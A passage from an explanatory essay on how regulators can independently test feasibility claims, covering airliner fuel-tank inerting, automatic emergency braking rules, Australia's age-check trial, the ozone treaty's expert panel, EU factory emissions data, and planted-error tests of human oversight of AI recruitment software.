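| Short delay, exemptions for firms that cannot comply | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | 33% |
| Long delay, serious harm, no exemptions | $3 billion | $12 billion | 20% |

The regulator should carry more of the burden of proof when a mistake would stop the supply of something people need, when it cannot correct the mistake without punishing firms that complied early, and when the delay is short and certain to end. It should also carry more of the burden when the people who would pay cannot improve the technology. For example, refiners were required to buy cellulosic ethanol when nobody was making it.

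The burden of proof should fall on companies when the danger is serious, substitutes are on sale, or the companies hold most of the evidence. American pesticide law works roughly this way. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977), once the government has produced initial evidence of a hazard, the manufacturer must prove that the pesticide is safe. Exemptions make this default much less risky. For instance, an accessibility rule with an undue-burden defence can presume that most governments can comply and excuse those that prove they cannot.

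A paint manufacturer that says it cannot meet a rule can test the substitutes its competitors sell, under the conditions in which its customers use them, and give the regulator all the results, including those that weaken its case. Companies can fairly object that they cannot prove that no substitute would work, since no manufacturer can test every pigment in the world.

The burden of proof can also change over time. A regulator might grant a first delay fairly easily, with a fixed end date, and require much stronger proof for a second. The 1970 Clean Air Act went further and let the EPA suspend each limit only once.

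## How can policymakers test a feasibility claim independently?

Officials who doubt a feasibility claim can collect their own evidence instead of relying on the firms that made it. They can build the missing device, test products already on sale, run a public trial, appoint a standing panel of experts or measure what working factories achieve. California, for example, certified suppliers' exhaust devices in 1964 and sent experts to question battery makers in 1995. Officials usually learn more from these methods about whether something works than about what it will cost.

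### Building a prototype for aircraft fuel tanks

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank, inside the body of the plane. On many airliners, air-conditioning equipment beneath this tank heats it, so leftover fuel evaporates and mixes with the air inside.

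An explosion in a fuel tank requires vapour, oxygen and something to ignite them. Regulators had concentrated on preventing sparks. But investigators never established for certain what ignited the vapour on Flight 800, and they recommended making the vapour less flammable as well. One way to do this is inerting, which replaces much of the air above the fuel with nitrogen. Military aircraft had used inerting for decades, but *Fuel Tank Protection*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the military systems as too heavy and unreliable for airliners.

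In July 2000 the FAA asked an advisory group to study whether fuel tank inerting could work on passenger planes. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Team Reports* (2001) show that representatives of Boeing and British Airways chaired the group. Its other members included airlines, pilots, regulators and nitrogen suppliers. Flight International quoted the group's draft conclusion that inerting would have "costs that far exceed the benefits" and reported its strong recommendation for more research. The acting head of the accident investigators said she was disappointed and noted that a Boeing 737 had recently exploded in Thailand.

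#### The oxygen limit

Ordinary air is about 21% oxygen. The FAA had told the group to count a tank as inert only below 10% oxygen, unless it had data showing otherwise. Military designers used 9% because their tanks have to survive enemy fire. An airliner's tank mainly has to survive sparks from faulty equipment, which are much weaker than enemy fire.

FAA engineers tested whether airliners needed such a low limit. *Evaluation of Fuel Tank Flammability and the FAA Inerting System* (Burns, Cavage and colleagues, 2004) describes how the engineers set off sparks in a small test tank of fuel vapour. With less than 12% oxygen, they measured no rise in pressure at sea level or at 10,000 feet. At 40,000 feet the limit was about 14.5%.

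The higher limit saves a lot of nitrogen. If the gases in a tank mix well, the amount of pure nitrogen it takes to lower the oxygen from 21% to c% is

N = ln(21 / c)

where N is the volume of nitrogen divided by the volume of the space above the fuel. Reaching 12% takes 0.56 volumes and reaching 9% takes 0.85, or about half as much again. The difference is larger in practice, because the nitrogen that aircraft systems produce still contains some oxygen.

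#### How the simpler system works

The FAA's prototype, which Smithsonian magazine's *Safer Fuel Tanks* describes in detail, works as follows:

1. It takes a little of the hot, compressed air that the engines already produce.
2. A heat exchanger cools this air from about 177°C to 82°C, and a filter removes dirt and oil.
3. The air enters tubes packed with hollow fibres as thin as a hair. Oxygen passes through the fibre walls more easily than nitrogen does, and the system vents it outside.
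4. The remaining nitrogen-rich air flows into the fuel tank and pushes ordinary air out.
5. During descent, rising air pressure forces outside air into the tank, so the system supplies nitrogen faster.

Earlier designs had needed a separate air compressor, which added weight and cost. When the FAA proposed the rule in 2005, it explained that using the engines' air removed the need for a compressor, and that its engineers had simplified the pipes that spread nitrogen through the tank. Other industries had already used the hollow fibres for years to supply oxygen to patients and to keep fruit and vegetables fresh in transport. Members of the public had suggested the fibres to the FAA in comments in 1997, four years before the advisory group reported.

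The FAA had its simplified design by May 2002 and shared it with industry. That November Boeing applied to put a version on the 747. AVweb's *Affordable Explosion Prevention* reported on a newly unveiled prototype that weighed 160 pounds (73 kg), about a tenth as much as a typical military system. The agency then tested it in flight on an Airbus A320 and on the 747 that NASA used to carry the space shuttle. According to Burns and colleagues, it operated as expected. The FAA estimated in 2005 that buying and installing a system in an existing plane would cost $140,000 to $225,000.

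#### From the prototype to the rule

The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) set a performance standard that limits how much of the time a tank's vapour may be flammable. Airbus, the European regulator and several airlines called the rule premature and wanted more research into the risk of explosions. An organisation of accident victims also wanted more research, but to find a technology that would eliminate flammable vapour. The FAA replied that existing methods were good enough and that it would be "a mistake to delay this rule".

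The advisory group had a better case in 2001 than this outcome might suggest. Nobody was selling a light inerting system for airliners, and the strict oxygen limit had come from the FAA itself. The group was right that more research was worth doing, but the useful research took only about a year because FAA engineers worked on a narrower problem than protecting a bomber.

Defense Daily's *Hunt for ignition sources does not eliminate dangerous vapors* reported that the prototype did not make enough nitrogen to protect the wing tanks too. This mattered less because wing tanks usually stay cooler and the rule focused on the most flammable tanks. A few test flights also couldn't show how often the equipment would break down in daily use, so airlines tried approved systems on two Boeing 747s and two 737s before the FAA adopted the rule.

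A prototype also could not show whether the protection was worth the money. The FAA expected the rule to prevent one or two accidents in 35 years, and Airbus argued that this benefit did not justify the cost. That argument helps explain why the rule came almost six years after the prototype.

### Testing cars already on sale

Building a device is unnecessary if someone already sells one. In 2024 NHTSA, the American car safety regulator, adopted a rule on automatic emergency braking, which uses cameras or radar to detect a likely crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its main requirements for new cars and light trucks:

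- They must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph.
- They must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.
- They must brake automatically at up to 90 mph for an imminent crash with a vehicle, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. At the highest speeds, the brakes have to engage but do not have to prevent the crash.

High speeds make the decision to brake much harder. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, the braking distance d and the latest time t at which it can start braking are

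d = v² / 2a and t = v / 2a

where v is the car's speed, a is how quickly it slows down, and t counts back from the moment it would hit the vehicle without braking. If a is 8 metres per second squared, roughly what good brakes achieve on a dry road, the results are:

| Speed | Braking distance | Latest time to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 8 metres | 0.7 seconds before impact |
| 50 mph | 31 metres | 1.4 seconds before impact |
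| 62 mph | 48 metres | 1.7 seconds before impact |

At 62 mph the system therefore has to act while an attentive driver might still be planning to change lanes. Braking too early could annoy that driver or cause a rear-end crash. The rule makes this easier in its fastest tests, because the test driver is already braking, though not hard enough.

#### What one passing car proves

NHTSA tested several recent models before adopting its automatic emergency braking rule, and a 2023 Toyota Corolla hybrid avoided hitting the vehicle ahead in the required tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main lobby group, replied that only this vehicle had met the stopping requirement. Toyota was among the companies that petitioned for changes to the rule, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

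One passing car refutes the claim that no known technology can meet the requirement. The Corolla's pass also suggests that the technology need not be expensive, since a Corolla is not a luxury car. But a heavy pickup has different brakes and needs its sensors in different places, so its maker may have more work to do. NHTSA estimated an average extra cost of about $23 per vehicle, assuming that most models needed only better software. The Corolla's result cannot confirm that assumption, because other models may need new hardware.

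A few successful runs are also weak evidence of reliability. If a car passes all five test runs, its true success rate could be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A carmaker needs stronger evidence than that, because it has to be confident that any car the government picks will pass.

Track tests provide even less evidence about false braking. The rule includes two checks for it, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars, but real roads are far more varied. To be 95% confident that a model brakes wrongly less than once in 100,000 miles, a tester would have to drive it about 300,000 miles without any false braking. Carmakers and insurers could supply such evidence from cars already on the road.

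Supporters of the rule can also read too much into existing products. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) argues that carmakers should be able to comply because 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. But carmakers installed many of these systems under a voluntary agreement with a much lower standard. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that a system could qualify by slowing a car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, so a car could pass the 25 mph test even if it hit the target at 15 mph. The institute adds that many current systems perform much better, but the 90% figure does not show how many could meet the 2024 rule.

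#### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The carmakers' alliance sued on 17 January 2025. Its statement that day, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), called for the rule's repeal while describing the technology as "game-changing". The court paused the lawsuit the following month so that the new administration could review the rule. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

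On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The original dates remain in force unless the agency adopts the proposal after public comment. In NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

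This is reasonable evidence for giving carmakers more time on those two conditions. But the announcement included no pass rates, so outsiders cannot judge whether a two-year delay is the right length. The delay would also cover low-speed braking in daylight, which is much easier. NHTSA could keep the 2029 date for that part and postpone only the tests that many cars fail. NHTSA had estimated that the full rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

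### Australia's trial of age checks

A public trial can compare many products at once. In November 2024, Australia passed a law requiring social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from having accounts. At about the same time, the government began a trial of age-checking technologies and hired the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies such products, to run it.

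The evaluators examined about 60 products from 48 suppliers. Some products read an identity document, some estimated age from a face, and others inferred it from records such as how long someone had used an email address. The evaluators checked the suppliers' claims, interviewed their staff and tested products in a laboratory. More than a thousand school students also tried some of them.

The final report, published in September 2025, concluded that companies could check users' ages privately and effectively, with no substantial technological obstacles. It found no single method that suited every service. Age estimates based on faces were less reliable near the age limit and less accurate for some ethnic groups. Some suppliers were also preparing to keep more personal data than they needed, in case investigators asked for it later.

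The Australian broadcaster ABC reported during the trial that face scans estimated students' ages to within 18 months only 85% of the time. Whether this is good enough depends on how a platform uses the estimate. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with that accuracy. The table shows how many people would pass if the platform required an estimated age of at least 16, or at least 18.

| Person's true age | Pass if the cut-off is 16 | Pass if the cut-off is 18 |
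|---|---|---|
| Exactly 15 | 17% | 0.2% |
| Exactly 17 | 83% | 17% |
| Exactly 20 | Nearly 100% | 97% |

With a cut-off of 18, hardly any 15-year-olds would get through, but most 17-year-olds would need to prove their age in another way. The trial's evaluators supported sending people with a doubtful result to a second check. Real errors can be larger than the bell curve suggests, since the scans estimated some 15-year-olds to be in their twenties or thirties.

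Critics questioned the trial's independence as well as its findings. The company running it earns money by certifying age checks, so it benefits if more countries require them. Suppliers chose whether to enter, and those with poor products had little reason to. Students trying a product at school also had less motive to cheat than a 14-year-old at home, who might get an older sibling to do the face scan or use software that hides which country they are in. Digital-rights groups added that even an accurate system would make adults give up some privacy.

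The trial was fairly strong evidence that suppliers had usable products, but weaker evidence that those products would keep children off social media. The law set no minimum accuracy, so the evaluators had no pass mark to apply. In January 2026, a month after the law took effect, the Australian regulator said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure shows that platforms could act on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts or how many adults lost theirs by mistake.

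### A standing panel for the ozone treaty

Technology keeps changing after a trial's evaluators publish their report. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, deals with this through a permanent Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The panel's committees of specialists come from industry, government, universities and other organisations. They review alternatives to the banned chemicals and examine countries' requests for exemptions.

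Under rules that governments adopted in 1992, a country could keep producing a banned chemical for an essential use only if that use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and no acceptable alternative was technically and economically feasible. The country also had to show that users had done what they reasonably could to reduce their needs, and that existing or recycled stocks would not be enough.

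The panel's answers varied with the use. Richer countries stopped producing halons, a group of firefighting chemicals, at the end of 1993. Governments allowed no new production for 1994 because alternatives worked for most purposes and old equipment contained enough halon to recycle for the rest. Asthma inhaler manufacturers, however, had to develop a new propellant and test the medicines again in patients, so the panel recommended exemptions for years while they did so.

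Methyl bromide is a more difficult case. Farmers used this gas to kill soil pests before planting crops such as strawberries. Richer countries agreed to stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses. A country that wanted an exemption had to describe the crop and the alternatives its farmers had tried, and show that it was working to find others. The specialists could recommend all, part or none of the amount requested, or say they could not assess the request and ask for more information. Governments then made the final decision.

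The United States received exemptions for about 9,500 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005 and 235 tonnes in 2016. Repeated reviews allowed the exemptions to shrink as alternatives improved, although eleven years is a long time for an exception. The amounts also depended on political bargaining, in which the United States pushed hard for large exemptions.

A panel like this can distinguish between uses much better than a general ban can. Its weakness is that the people who know most about a chemical often work for companies that make or use it. On the ozone panel, some industry experts worked for firms that had already adopted substitutes or hoped to sell them, so they had reason to challenge a competitor who said substitution was impossible.

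### Measurements from working factories

The European Union collects data from factories to decide how much pollution they may emit. A European Commission office in Seville organises a group of national officials, companies and environmental organisations for each industry. Each group sends detailed questionnaires to plants and identifies the "best available techniques" for limiting pollution. A technique counts as available if it is developed well enough for the industry to use under economically and technically viable conditions, even if nobody uses it in the country concerned.

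The groups then work out the range of emissions that plants achieve with those techniques. Permits for existing plants must normally reflect the new limits within four years. An authority can allow higher emissions if a plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit.

Suppose eight cement plants with the same kind of filter report average dust emissions of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 12 and 20 milligrams per cubic metre over a year. Five already meet a limit of 5. Officials would still have to find out why the last two emit so much more. The limit is probably feasible for those plants too if they have neglected their filters, but it may not be if they use a raw material that produces finer dust.

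Whether a plant can meet a limit also depends on the period over which emissions are averaged. A plant that averages 4 milligrams over a year may emit 12 on its worst day, so a daily limit of 5 is much stricter than a yearly one. People who disagree about whether plants can meet a limit may be assuming different averaging periods.

Data from many plants are better evidence of ordinary performance than a single successful test, and can show how results vary with age, fuel or maintenance. But they describe only what companies have already done, so if no company has had a reason to install a better filter, the questionnaires will not show what such a filter could achieve. The process also takes years. The EU has since set up a separate centre to assess emerging techniques, and a 2024 revision of the law requires authorities to set the strictest limits within the range that a particular plant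 can achieve.

### Evidence from suppliers and other countries

Suppliers are useful sources because they profit when a rule creates customers. This also gives them a reason to exaggerate, as American officials found when they relied on cellulosic ethanol producers' forecasts. A regulator can ask a supplier for a written offer that states a price, quantity, delivery date and performance guarantee. A company that has to pay if its product fails will usually be more careful about what it promises. The regulator can also ask which customers have tested the product and rejected it.

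Products sold abroad are often the easiest working examples to find, but the foreign rule has to be similar to the domestic one. The European Union has required automatic emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024. The international standard it uses requires a car to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to about 25 mph. Above that speed, the car only has to reduce the speed of impact. European cars therefore show that manufacturers can install the equipment across the market, but not that they can meet the American requirement at 62 mph.

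### An ordered procedure

These methods work best in a sequence that starts with cheap questions:

1. **Restate the rule's minimum demand.** Write down the required result, the exceptions, the permitted errors and the deadline. Ask objectors which part they cannot meet, and what would have to improve before they could. The FAA asked its advisory group for this in 2000, in case it recommended against inerting.
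2. **Look for any working example.** Include other countries, other industries and small suppliers, and check whether the conditions match.
3. **Ask people who would profit from compliance.** Request prices and delivery dates as well as opinions.
4. **Test the most promising method.** Use the conditions in the rule, include difficult cases, and publish the failures. Objectors should be able to check the method before anyone relies on it.
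5. **Separate cost from possibility.** If the method works but is expensive, consider exemptions, subsidies or a later date instead of more basic research.
6. **Phase in what is ready.** Fund research on the rest with a fixed end date, and decide in advance what will happen if the research fails.

The last step matters because research without an end date can become a permanent exemption. A regulator might announce that after two years it will set a limit based on the best available results, or prohibit the one use that nobody can make safe. The earlier question of who carries the burden of proof then applies only to what the tests leave uncertain.

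#### Applying it to human oversight of AI

From December 2027, the AI Act will require effective human oversight of software that screens job applicants. Companies might reasonably object that researchers have not solved automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

At a minimum, the Act requires that a person be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject a result and stop the system. It does not require that automation bias be eliminated or that the person catch every mistake.

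Airports already have a way to measure this kind of attention. X-ray machines at security checkpoints can insert a false image of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then record whether the screener notices. Officials could ask companies that sell this software, and firms that audit recruitment systems, what it would cost to adapt the idea.

They could then test it with old or invented applications, so that nobody loses a job because of the experiment. The software would appear to reject 200 people who plainly meet the job's stated requirements, and recruiters would review these cases among many ordinary ones. If they caught 140 of the 200 mistakes, their success rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A second group should review the same applications without the software's advice. If that group recognized 85% of the 200 as qualified, the advice would be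 making recruiters worse at identifying qualified applicants.

The test has to use a realistic workload, since people read more carefully when they have plenty of time. Suppose recruiters catch 70% of the errors if they spend five minutes on each application, but only 30% if they spend one minute. For 1,000 applications, the slower review takes about 83 hours and the faster one 17. At €30 an hour, the slower review costs about €2,000 more. A company should not present this extra cost as an unsolved problem in psychology.

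Regulators could immediately require a stop button, the power to overrule the software and regular tests with planted errors. They would need more evidence before choosing a pass mark for the tests, because the right one may differ between recruitment and medical diagnosis. A research programme could settle the pass mark by a fixed date. If recruiters still missed most errors, regulators could forbid companies from relying on human review as their main protection against wrongful rejections.

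### Costs, capture and expertise

Independent testing costs money, although often little compared with the rule itself. Australia budgeted about A$6.5 million for its age-check trial. A test is worth doing when

q × L > C + W

where q is the chance that it leads to a better decision, L is the loss that this decision avoids, C is the cost of the test and W is the cost of waiting for the result. Suppose a wrong decision would cost $500 million, the test has a 10% chance of preventing it, and the test costs $6 million. The expected benefit is $50 million, so the test is easily worthwhile if nobody has to wait. If it delays a useful rule by six months, at a cost of $250 million, it is not. Regulators should therefore run most tests before the deadline, during the lead time that firms already have.

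Firms can also design products to pass a test. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on ordinary roads and found that one of the company's cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. Unannounced tests and checks on products already in use make such cheating harder, but they add to the cost.

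Expert panels have a similar problem with independence. Greenpeace reported in 2015 that more than half the members of the European group reviewing pollution limits for large power plants worked for the companies concerned or their lobby groups. Excluding industry would remove much of the relevant knowledge, so it is better to publish members' interests, include suppliers and firms that already comply, and let dissenting members publish their disagreement. Even then, environmental groups and small suppliers may not have the money to send people to years of technical meetings.

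Governments also need staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. The FAA had its own fire laboratory, engineers who understood fuel tanks, and access to a NASA aircraft. Few agencies have comparable resources. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the same year the office published its study of how industries had met workplace safety rules. Britain has created a government institute whose researchers test advanced AI models, but companies can offer them much higher salaries. Agencies can share laboratories or hire universities for particular tests, as long as they keep enough experts to decide what to test and check the results.
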